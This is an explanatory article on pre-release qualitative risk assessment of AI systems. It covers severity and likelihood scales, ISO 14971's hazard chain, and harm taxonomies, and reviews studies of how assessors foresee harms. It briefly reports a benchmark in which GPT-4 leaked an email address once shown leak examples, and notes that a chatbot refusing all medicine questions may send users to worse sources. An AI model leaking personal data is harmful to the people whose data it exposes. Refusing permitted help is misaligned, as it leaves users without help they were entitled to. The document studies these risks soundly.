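# Qualitative risk assessment of AI systems before release: which harms to list and how to weigh them

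## How a qualitative risk assessment works

A qualitative risk assessment of an AI system is a documented judgement about the harms the system may cause. The assessor, who may be one person or a team, rates how bad and how likely each harm is in ordered words such as "minor" and "major", not in measured quantities. Assessors usually work for the company that built the system or the organisation that plans to use it. The assessment helps their employer decide whether to release the system, change it first, limit who may use it, or drop it.

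The method is older than AI. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven traces structured risk analysis to the period after the Second World War, when aviation and aerospace were growing and nuclear power stations caused concern. Van Vroonhoven convened the working group responsible for ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Much of the vocabulary that AI assessors use comes from this engineering tradition. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes risk assessment, which examines one system, from risk management, which includes such assessments and is the continuous work by which an organisation handles all its risks.

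### The basic terms

Harm is damage to a person's body, mind, money, rights or relationships. ISO 14971 defines it more narrowly, as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which suits a heart monitor better than a system that decides who receives a benefit. A hazard is a feature or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose is a hazard, and it causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

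Severity (called consequence or impact in some tools) is how bad a harm is for the people it affects. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period and number of uses. Exposure is how many people encounter the hazard, how often, and for how long. If fifty people and fifty million people ask the same chatbot the same questions, each person has the same chance of getting a bad answer, but the larger group will suffer about a million times as many injuries.

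Risk combines a hazard's severity with its likelihood. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is that a language model's output encodes bias against some groups. To express this hazard as a risk, the assessor rates its severity as "critical", because the output may lead to injury or to serious errors about many people. The assessor then rates its likelihood as "occasional", which here means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

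A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a spending limit. Inherent risk is the risk before new controls are added, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. When a safeguard is a fixed part of the design, van Vroonhoven advises against estimating inherent risk as if the product lacked it.

Businesses also use "risk" more broadly, to mean anything that may upset an organisation's plans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the general standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it by the probability and severity of harm. An assessor who uses the business definition can list many fines, overruns and instances of bad publicity without considering the people whom the system injures.

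### The steps in order

The assessor starts by describing what the system does, who will use it, whom it will affect, and where it will be used. For a medical device, the description covers the patients' age, any limits in their dexterity or cognition, and whether the user is a professional in a hospital or a lay person at home. The assessor also defines what counts as misuse. The assessment includes any misuse that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable, which ISO 14971 calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, some customers will ask a chatbot sold for drafting letters how much ibuprofen a child can take.

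Next the assessor lists hazards and the harms they could lead to. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that build or buy AI, assigns this task to a team that includes data scientists, lawyers, security staff, experts in the service concerned and end users. The team should note as many scenarios as it can, however unlikely they seem. Under ISO 14971, separate chains of events get separate entries, since one hazard can produce harms of very different severity. Van Vroonhoven explains that listing only the worst case is a mistake, because a milder harm may be common enough to be the larger risk. The later steps rate only the harms on this list.

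The assessor then rates each entry for severity and for likelihood. On one of van Vroonhoven's scales, severity rises from minor to major, critical and fatal, and likelihood rises from improbable to remote, occasional, probable and frequent. These words need definitions, or two assessors will use them differently. Severity levels can depend on whether an injury threatens life, leaves permanent damage or heals. Likelihood levels need a unit, which for a medical device may be a single use, a procedure, an hour of operation or a whole population.

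Many assessors combine the two ratings in a risk matrix, a table that gives a risk rating for each pair of severity and likelihood. They then compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer writes these criteria into its plan before it estimates any risk, so that the people who judge the results cannot quietly change the criteria to fit them. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on laws, technical standards and the state of the art as well as the matrix.

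If a risk is too high, the assessor looks for controls, which ISO 14971 ranks in order of preference. The best option is a design in which the dangerous situation cannot arise. The next is a protective measure, such as a cover or an alarm, and the last is information for the user, such as warnings and training. For the chatbot, the designers might block all answers about doses, check every dose against a pharmacy database before the user sees it, or print a line telling the user to ask a pharmacist. Besides controls, the UK toolkit allows an organisation to accept a risk or transfer the liability to somebody else, such as an insurer. Ziosi and colleagues leave both responses out of their account of mitigation because neither reduces harm.

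The assessor rates every risk again with the controls in place and checks that the controls have not created new risks. For example, a chatbot that refuses all questions about medicines may send a worried parent to a worse source. The assessor also considers the residual risks together, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

Somebody with the authority then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, a medical device maker may ask whether the benefits outweigh it. If they do not, the maker has to change the product, narrow its intended use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for instance) or abandon it. AI developers can also use staged release, giving the system to a small group first and widening access if no serious harm appears.

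The last step is to set a review date and arrange to collect evidence before then. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must set up methods for collecting information before the product goes on sale, and must seek out reports instead of waiting for complaints. The UK toolkit advises teams to consider reassessing after trial releases and when the underlying model changes, which happens several times a year for many AI products.

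### From hazard to harm in ISO 14971

The device standard contains one refinement that helps a good deal with AI. Between the hazard and the harm it places a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. Likelihood then has two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation, once it has occurred, leads to harm. The probability of harm is their product:

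P = P1 × P2

The split is optional, but van Vroonhoven calls it helpful. It guards against assuming that a hazardous situation always ends in harm, which amounts to setting P2 at 1. The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes this error as common.

The chain also covers hazards that consist of words. ISO 14971 lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, along with electrical energy and chemicals. Readers find this confusing, according to the Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, because information can injure someone only indirectly, when a person reads it and acts on it.

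Suppose that a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers about doses, and that 1 in 50 of those wrong answers leads to an injury. The hazard is the wrong dose. The hazardous situation is a person with that dose on the screen and a medicine to take, and for simplicity every wrong answer counts as one. P1 is then 1/1,000 and P2 is 1/50, so

P = 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

One answer in 50,000 leads to an injury, which makes 20 injuries in a million answers.

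Before release, the assessor could measure only the first of these numbers. The developer can put dose questions to the chatbot and have pharmacists check the replies. The test has to be large. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of finding no errors. It takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The questions also have to resemble those of real users, who misspell drug names and forget to mention a child's weight.

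Testing the model cannot measure P2, because it depends on how far the dose is off, whether the user believes it, whether the user reads the leaflet in the box, and whether a pharmacist or a relative steps in. A study with volunteers, reports about similar products or a toxicologist's opinion might narrow it down, but before release it remains largely a judgement. If the assessor can say only that P2 lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5, the estimate runs from 2 to 200 injuries per million answers. The figure of a million answers is itself a forecast of demand.

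Even with a poor estimate of P2, the chain shows where a control acts. A database check that catches nine wrong doses in ten lowers P1 to 1 in 10,000 and cuts the injuries tenfold, from 20 to 2. The tenfold reduction holds whatever the assessor believes about P2, provided that the errors the check misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. A printed warning can only lower P2, so its effect is as uncertain as P2, which is a practical reason for ranking warnings last.

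### Words, scores and probabilities

Assessors can express a risk in three ways. A qualitative assessment uses only ordered words. A scored assessment, which the standards call "semi-quantitative", turns ordered answers into points and adds or multiplies them. A quantitative assessment estimates the probability and size of the harm in real units, such as injuries per million answers or euros per year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts all three. Ziosi and colleagues list its examples, including a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

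Assessors usually rate risks in words when data are missing, as they nearly always are for a new AI system. A rating such as "unlikely" does not imply that anyone has measured a rate. The UK toolkit acknowledges the lack of historical data and tells teams to combine what records they have with model tests, expert judgement and trials. Khlaaf gives a more basic reason why figures are hard to obtain, which is that software and hardware fail differently. Engineers can state how often a valve or a relay fails because such parts fail at random, at rates measured over many identical parts. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often users create those conditions, and can change suddenly when users' requests change.

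Scores look more exact than words, and the UK toolkit shows what they can and cannot carry. The team scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. Each likelihood level has a range of probabilities, but the scale specifies no period or number of uses. For the chatbot this gap decides the result. Measured per answer, an injury has a probability of 0.002%, which is "rare" and scores 1. Measured over all the answers that the chatbot gives, the chance of at least one injury climbs through every level:

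| Likelihood level in the UK toolkit | Probability range | Dose answers at which the chance of at least one injury falls in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1, rare | under 5% | fewer than about 2,600 |
| 2, unlikely | 5% to 20% | about 2,600 to 11,200 |
| 3, possible | 20% to 50% | about 11,200 to 34,700 |
| 4, likely | 50% to 80% | about 34,700 to 80,500 |
| 5, almost certain | over 80% | more than about 80,500 |

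With an impact of 4, the same chatbot scores 4 or 20 depending on a choice that the assessor may never have written down. A million answers with 20 injuries and a million answers with 2,000 injuries both count as "almost certain", the top likelihood level, so only the impact score can reflect the difference. Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a catastrophe at likelihood 1 the same score, 5, as a negligible nuisance at likelihood 5. Teams using the toolkit can add weights and are told to compare each risk with the organisation's stated appetite for risk. This may catch some of these cases, but only if somebody checks the likelihood and impact scores separately.

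Some researchers are dissatisfied with words and scores and argue for real quantities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing the method that nuclear engineers use to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor core, and how probable each sequence is. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and spread to chemical plants and aviation, where the probability of catastrophic failure must in some cases be below one in a billion per flight hour. It is attractive because it was built for rare disasters, which have no long record of past cases. The analyst breaks a disaster into steps, estimates each step from whatever evidence exists, and writes down the assumptions so that others can challenge them. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current AI assessments often leave such assumptions unstated,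 and that the coarse risk categories in developers' own safety policies group very different dangers together.

Their framework estimates risk in broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, and favours covering many possible harms over being precise about a few. They do not claim that AI risk can be quantified as a reactor's can. A neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that no diagram shows.

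Others reply that numbers without data behind them mislead. Ziosi and colleagues draw on older risk research to warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when officials use them to compare unlike risks or allocate money. Discrimination is hard to capture in a clear estimate, and there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. The two camps overlap, since Wisakanto and Richard Mallah both worked on the probabilistic framework and also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

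The drug-dose example suggests accepting part of each side's argument. "Twenty injuries per million answers" would mislead readers, who would take a guess about P2 for a finding. "Unlikely" would be worse in one respect, because it leaves out the part that the developer could have measured. An honest entry would give the tested error rate and the size of the test, a band for P2 and the name of whoever supplied it, and the expected number of answers. It would describe severity in words. Such an entry takes a few lines, and a later reviewer can correct each part as reports come in.

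### What NIST and ISO/IEC ask for

Two general documents shape much of this work, and neither prescribes a scale. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary (OECD, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026) and sorts the work into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility and sets policies (Govern), describes the system's context and identifies risks (Map), analyses them with qualitative or quantitative tools (Measure), and ranks and acts on them (Manage). NIST is revising the framework, and in July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company that takes its list of harms from the framework may therefore find less on these topics in the next edition.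 Wisakanto and colleagues object that the framework and related ISO standards deal mainly with organisational processes and tend to defer to the priorities of the companies that provide the models.

The other document, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), offers guidance on impact assessment, a documented review of how a system may affect people. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and models, where it will operate, the people it directly affects, the benefits and harms it may bring them, its possible failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures to address all of these. An annex includes a template for the assessment.

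The organisation decides which systems need a full assessment. Under ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025, a company that assesses only "high-risk" systems should document its definition of the term, and it can use a shorter assessment to decide which systems qualify. It should consider reassessing a system when the intended use, users, data, performance, surroundings or law changes. If such a change calls for reassessment, the company should finish the reassessment before making the change.

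## What lists of AI harms contain

Assessors can start from the lists of AI harms that companies, universities and public bodies have published, which saves work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 documents that classify the risks of AI and sorted their contents into 24 subjects. The average document covered 8 of these subjects and the broadest covered 20, so the choice of list strongly affects which harms a team considers.

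### Four lists

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts harms by the part of life they damage. Its *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists five kinds of impact: physical (bodily health), psychological (mental health and cognitive functioning), economic (money and property), societal (communities, institutions and shared systems) and individual autonomy (personal decisions and freedoms). For each kind, Anthropic considers seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and the feasibility of mitigation.

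Scale and affected populations together roughly correspond to exposure. Duration distinguishes brief harms, such as a bad evening, from lasting ones, such as a ten-year debt. Causality presumably means how directly the harm follows from the model, and technology contribution means how much the model adds to what people could do without it, though Anthropic does not define either term. It also publishes no levels for any of the factors. The company has used the list to examine models that operate a computer, among other things, and has a separate policy for catastrophic risks.

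Microsoft's *Types of harm*, as it stood in 2024, is much more concrete. It has 39 entries under five headings: injury, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, environmental impact, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Each entry has a definition, questions for the design team and an example. The example for "inadequate fail-safes" is an automatic door that fails to detect someone in a wheelchair during an evacuation and traps them.

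The team then rates each category of harm by severity, scale, probability and frequency. Scale is how widely the harm spreads across a population, and frequency is how often the same person or group experiences it. Rating the two separately helps distinguish harms that have similar totals. A chatbot that upsets a million people once produces about as many upsetting conversations as one that upsets the same thousand people every night for three years, but the thousand regular users are likely to be far worse off.

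The repository that Slattery and colleagues maintain is a collection of other people's lists. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
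- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

More than three quarters of the documents discuss system safety, and more than three quarters discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% discuss risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3% (two documents) discuss the welfare of AI systems. These percentages measure how often the documents discuss a harm, which may have little to do with how likely or severe it is.

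Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems, 38% to human decisions, and the rest to an interaction of the two or to no clear source. Intended and unintended outcomes account for 35% each. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it. They recommend the repository's 24 subjects as a checklist for design reviews, but it contains no ratings of likelihood or severity, so the assessor has to do all the rating. They have not tested whether people outside the team would classify a new risk the same way.

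The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made its list for a different purpose, to sort reports of incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed it while coding about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news and other reports. They count something as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. They therefore did not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes.

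Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm. They also separate harm events, which have occurred, from harm issues, which reasonably could occur. Suppose a self-driving car misses a red light when the sun is low. If it injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, the fault is still a harm issue because it could injure someone at another crossing.

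In a later overview, CSET divides harms that have not occurred into three grades. A harm is probable if a system already in use has a known weakness, implied if evidence from a comparable system points to it, and speculative if it depends on systems or conditions that do not yet exist. Almost all the harms in a pre-release assessment are ones the system has not yet caused. If the team labels each entry with its grade, readers can see whether the team found the weakness in a test, saw the harm in a similar product, or imagined it.

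### Money, mind and body

The four lists differ most in how they treat individual people's losses.

| List | Financial harm | Psychological harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Financial consequences, property | Mental health, cognitive functioning | Bodily health and well-being |
| Microsoft | Credit discrimination, unfair pricing, exploitation of workers, loss of paid expert work | Over-reliance on automation, distortion of reality, lost self-esteem or reputation, addiction, identity theft, misattribution | Over-reliance on safety features, inadequate fail-safes, exposure to toxic substances |
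| Slattery and colleagues | Fraud and scams, job losses, inequality | Toxic content, emotional dependence | Weapons and mass harm, unsafe reliance in a medical emergency |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Any inability to keep, have or get money | A possible category, which they did not record | Any injury, however slight, and death |

CSET's definition of financial harm is the broadest. It covers both a benefit that an agency wrongly stops and a payment that an AI agent sends to the wrong account. Microsoft's entries on economic loss concern discrimination, prices and labour, and its entry on benefits concerns refusals "due to biased standards". Microsoft has no entry for a system that bills the wrong person through plain error. Slattery and colleagues include fraud, but otherwise treat economic harm as harm to society. An assessor using their checklist would have to infer that "lack of capability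 or robustness" includes errors that lose a customer's rent money.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) provides an independent check on how well the lists cover psychological harm. It started from 18 documented cases and modelled six outcomes: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Microsoft's list has an entry for addiction, illustrated with the random rewards in video games, and the descriptions by Slattery and colleagues include emotional dependence. Neither names the other five outcomes. Microsoft's entry for "distortion of reality" covers deliberate misuse, such as someone controlling the devices in a former partner's home, so it does not include a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions without anybody meaning harm. Anthropic's phrase "mental health" covers most of these outcomes but is too general to remind an assessor of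 any particular one.

Microsoft also lists identity theft under psychological injury, and gives the example of someone using a cloned voice to open a bank account. The victim may well be distressed, but an assessor looking for financial harm under "economic loss" will not find identity theft there.

Physical injury is the harm people agree on most readily, and CSET's coders counted even scraped skin. Yet bodily injury is not one of the 24 subjects in the MIT repository, where it appears as a possible result of something else, such as false information. An assessor could go through all 24 without directly considering whether the system might hurt somebody.

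### Causes and effects on the same list

Injury has no entry of its own because the seven domains in Slattery and colleagues' list cover hazards as well as harms, as they state, although they present the list as a classification by effect. "False or misleading information" and "lack of capability or robustness" are hazards. So is "over-reliance", which Microsoft lists under both physical and psychological injury. Anthropic's five kinds of impact and CSET's categories of tangible harm are effects. CSET covers causes in a separate report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

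A list that mixes causes with effects can make one event look like several. If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, a parent follows its answer and the child goes to hospital, that is one physical harm on Anthropic's list but three entries on the MIT list: false information, over-reliance and lack of robustness.

The earlier estimate for this chatbot was 20 injuries in a million answers. An assessor who enters all 20 under each of the three subjects appears to have found 60, and a scored assessment that adds up points can count the same child three times. If the assessor instead divides the 20 among the subjects, each gets about 7, and every entry may fall below the level at which the company acts.

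When one event causes several harms, the assessor should record all of them. CSET gives the example of the Dutch tax authority's fraud model, which pushed families into debt and also treated immigrant families worse than others. Those are two harms because people suffered both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reported incidents, carries a warning that its counts overlap across categories for this reason. However, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes telling primary from secondary and tertiary impacts as "trickier than first meets the eye".

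Separate columns solve most of the problem, and the chain from hazard to harm in ISO 14971 already supplies them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, does something similar by listing the mechanisms through which each risk can arise. The risk that a model leaks personal information has three: the model may repeat data that somebody typed into the conversation, reproduce data from its training, or mix up the data of different customers. Eticas has tests for two of these and shows the third as an empty slot, so clients can see that it is untested.

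### Whether psychological harm belongs in a safety assessment

Safety engineers have traditionally worked to prevent physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, a draft from the University of York, argue that for AI systems they should add psychological harm. They reason that older industrial systems had few ways of harming a person's mind directly, so omitting such harm mattered little, but a chatbot can cause it with a single sentence. They cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which text tools promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the prompts. They also point to social media, where evidence of depression, addiction and disordered eating led lawmakers to broaden what they count as safety. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

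They then show how an existing technique, the bow-tie diagram, could handle it. The analyst puts an unwanted event, such as abusive output, in the middle. Its causes and the controls that might prevent it go on the left, and its consequences and the controls that might reduce them go on the right. More adversarial testing would go on the left, and a limit on how long a child can keep chatting would go on the right.

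Fearnley and colleagues would leave discrimination, damage to democracy and economic harm to a wider assessment of ethics. In their view, systemic harms develop over years through politics and culture, and no safety method can estimate them. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that "safety" had been stretched to "pretty much all values under the sun".

One of several objections to their own proposal is that people disagree about whether psychological harm has occurred at all. Hoffmann and Frase report that their coders disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Depending on their point of view, coders could classify the effect on the fans and the referee as disappointment or as emotional injury. If people cannot agree after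 an event whether harm occurred, they will find it even harder to agree beforehand on how likely it is.

Another difficulty is the low threshold for harm. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration and sadness. Nearly every product causes some harm by this definition. Fearnley and colleagues answer that a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. That is fair, but the judgment then depends entirely on a severity scale and on criteria for acceptance that they do not supply.

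Their reasons for excluding systemic harm also apply to some of the harms they include. Dependence on a companion chatbot can build up over months and mix with loneliness or trouble at home, so its causes are hard to separate too. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, conclude from such cumulative effects that emotional harms need their own frameworks. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) similarly argues that psychological and physical safety are connected but work through different mechanisms, and that examining the whole system suits psychological safety better than multiplying severity by probability.

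Others find the York proposal's definition of AI safety too narrow. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out a broad view of the field that clearly includes economic harm, bias and loss of privacy. Under the York proposal, a benefits model that bankrupts families would be a safety problem only because of the distress it caused them.

The objection about disagreement is the most serious, but it applies mainly to mild distress. A suicide or a psychotic episode that ends in hospital is as observable as a broken arm. Assessors could define severity by consequences that others can check, such as lost working days, treatment by a clinician, admission to hospital and death. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has already added psychological harm to the categories it took from CSET, and rates it on the same five levels as the others, from negligible to catastrophic. Dependence that develops slowly will remain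 hard to estimate before release. That is a reason to list it as "unknown" and arrange follow-up with users, because an assessor who leaves it out will not look for it later either.

### Measured impacts and lived harms

An assessment can list a harm and still miss it by measuring the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and distinguished impacts from harms. A harm is something a person lives through, while an impact is a construct, in that institutions decide what counts as one, how to measure it and who must answer for it. They warn that organisations may settle on measures that are easy for them to understand and manage but far from what people experience. They recommend defining impacts as close to the harms as possible, with the help of affected communities and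 experts from several fields.

In the Eticas test for leaked personal information, Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the tester just asked for an email address that was in the conversation, the model never revealed it. It revealed the address in 51% of trials after the tester showed it one example of such a leak, and in 84% after three examples. Eticas converts these rates into "severity" scores of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model on the highest, which gives it the worst grade. Using the highest score is sensible, since an average would hide how easily the model can be led to reveal the address.

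But the score is a failure rate, so it is the same whether the person whose address is leaked receives some extra spam or a message from a violent former partner. In ISO 14971's terms, it is close to P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and depends little on how bad the harm is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that a single leak in a regulated setting may justify a higher rating whatever the rate.

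Measures like this disclosure rate also have an advantage, because a company can test them before release and an outsider can repeat the test, whereas nobody can test for a stranger's fear. The remedy that Metcalf and colleagues propose takes time and requires affected people to judge a system they have not yet encountered. A team that cannot consult them can at least describe the harm next to the measure and explain why the two should rise and fall together. In the leakage example, that explanation would fail because the rate does not depend on who is looking for the address.

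### Ranking severity by order alone

People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than an inconvenience, without knowing how much worse. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank types of harm from only the order of their severity. They used 816 expert annotations, made in March and April 2024, of incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation records a type of harm and the group that suffered it, such as users, workers or vulnerable groups.

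The calculation puts the groups in order, from the least severely affected (rank 1) to the most severely affected (rank M). For each type of harm, it finds the share of cases that fell on each group. It then plots a curve that rises by one step of 1/M for each group while moving right by that group's share. The score, AIH, is the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, the area simplifies to

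AIH = (r − ½) / M,

where r is the average rank of the groups harmed. A score near 1 means that the harm falls mostly on the groups at the top of the order. Political and physical harms scored highest, and Vei and colleagues report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of the groups or added errors to the annotations.

The method ranks groups of people rather than injuries. If vulnerable groups are at the top, a brief upset to a vulnerable person raises the score more than the death of an ordinary user. The method also uses shares, which leave out the number of cases, so a type of harm with 5 incidents can outrank one with 500. The harm types overlap as well, since the list includes both "emotional and psychological" and "psychological".

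The score also depends on more than the order of the groups, because averaging their ranks treats every step between them as equal. Suppose there are three groups, and one type of harm falls entirely on the middle group while another falls half on the lowest and half on the highest. Both have an average rank of 2 and an AIH of 0.5. They are equally bad only if the step from the lowest group to the middle is the same size as the step from the middle to the highest, which is an assumption the method was meant to avoid.

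Assessors who rank injuries by severity can sometimes compare two hazards without averaging. For example, 10% of the injuries from one hazard might be critical or worse and 40% major or worse, compared with 5% and 30% for another hazard. If the first hazard's share is at least as high at every other level too, its typical injury is worse, however far apart the levels are. If the second hazard's figures were instead 5% and 60%, a smaller share of its injuries would be critical or worse, but a larger share would be major or worse. Assessors could not then compare the hazards by ranking alone and would have to judge how many major injuries are as bad as one critical injury.

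## Experiments on whether assessors foresee harms

Assessors can rate and rank only the harms they have thought of. Several research teams have studied how people come up with these harms by asking them to read a description of a product and name what could go wrong. Most teams used imagined products, so their results cannot show which harms happen.

### Three forms in one classroom

Many well-known assessment forms came out with no published evidence that they work. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three of them, from the US Chief Information Officers Council, Canada's Treasury Board and Microsoft. The participants were 38 university students in an AI ethics course who already knew some machine learning. During one 80-minute online class, teams of three or four completed a form, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, product manager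 or representative of the users.

The students assessed an imaginary video chatbot that looked and spoke like a person. Half assessed a general-purpose version, whose users choose the kind of character they talk to, and half assessed a version that holds first interviews with job applicants. Before and after the exercise, each student named the three issues that most needed attention, chose the most urgent of seven values (such as fairness, safety and privacy) and rated their excitement and concern about such systems from 1 to 5.

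Half of the students chose a different value the second time. Mean concern rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and mean excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Of the 19 students who changed their concern rating, 15 raised it.

The wording of the forms seems to have affected which harms the students named. All five students who newly listed stereotyping had used Microsoft's form, which prompts users to consider it. Several students became concerned about the general-purpose chatbot's effect on children after using the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18. The students who assessed that chatbot with other forms apparently did not think of children. Gaps in a published list, such as the missing entry for bodily injury in the MIT repository, are therefore more serious, because assessors may overlook harms that the list leaves out.

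It is less clear whether the forms broadened the students' thinking. Each student could list only three issues, so stereotyping may have displaced another issue. Also, no group discussed the chatbot without a form, and an hour of discussion alone might have raised concern.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their figures as suggestive. Caution is needed because teammates had just been talking to each other, and the five students who named stereotyping could have come from as few as two teams. The chance that two teams chosen at random both had Microsoft's form is roughly 1 in 10. If the five students had thought independently and the form made no difference, the chance that all five were among the 14 Microsoft users would be much lower, about 1 in 250.

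The differences in average ratings between the forms are weaker evidence still:

| Form | Students | Change in concern | Change in excitement | Change in responsibility assigned to machine learning experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Chief Information Officers Council | 12 | +0.42 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Canada's Treasury Board | 12 | +0.08 | −0.33 | +0.42 |
| Microsoft | 14 | +0.43 | −0.14 | +0.21 |

Concern rose by an average of 0.42 points among the 12 students who used the US form, or five points in total. The Canadian figure of 0.08 amounts to one point in total, so two or three students could account for the whole gap.

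The students' complaints are useful whatever the sample size. Those who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of every form did not fit a product without a fixed use. One student noted that the Canadian form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should contain.

### Tools that prompt people for harms

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that works inside the software where developers write and test instructions for a language model. It displays news reports of past AI failures that resemble the developer's project. A language model then suggests possible uses, the people each use would affect, and the harms those people might suffer. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram where developers can edit and add to these suggestions.

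The study involved 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a system for detecting toxic text, each using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with an academic list of 20 types of harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, they all listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

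People named an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than in their first attempt, 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after using the written guide. But users of the guide started to think more about high-stakes uses and people whom a product affects indirectly. Together with the classroom results, this suggests that a written list may change which harms people name without increasing the number.

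Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, then judged the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms collected. Neither average likelihood nor average severity differed significantly between the aids. However, the raters agreed so little that the study had little chance of detecting an improvement. It also tested people immediately after they used the tool, so the effect may fade.

The suggestions had drawbacks too. Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers might use an AI maths tutor to explain investment schemes, which some participants found interesting and others unrealistic. One participant warned that making people aware of harms without offering ways to address them could backfire, because "people have an empathy quota".

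Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, search for harms more systematically by using a table. Each row is a group of people and each column is a way the system can go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified applicant or accepting an unqualified one. For every cell, their software writes a short scenario addressed to the reader and ending with "you may be harmed because". Crowd workers and a language model then complete the sentence.

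The team tried this on five imagined systems, with 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They collected 4,113 answers, of which only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. For the hiring system, the crowd produced an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per group of people, GPT-3 produced 10.9, and the two together produced 13.6. For disease diagnosis, the figures were 8.2, 7.7 and 11.0. Part of the gain may come from having more answers, since the combined set had six per scenario instead of three.

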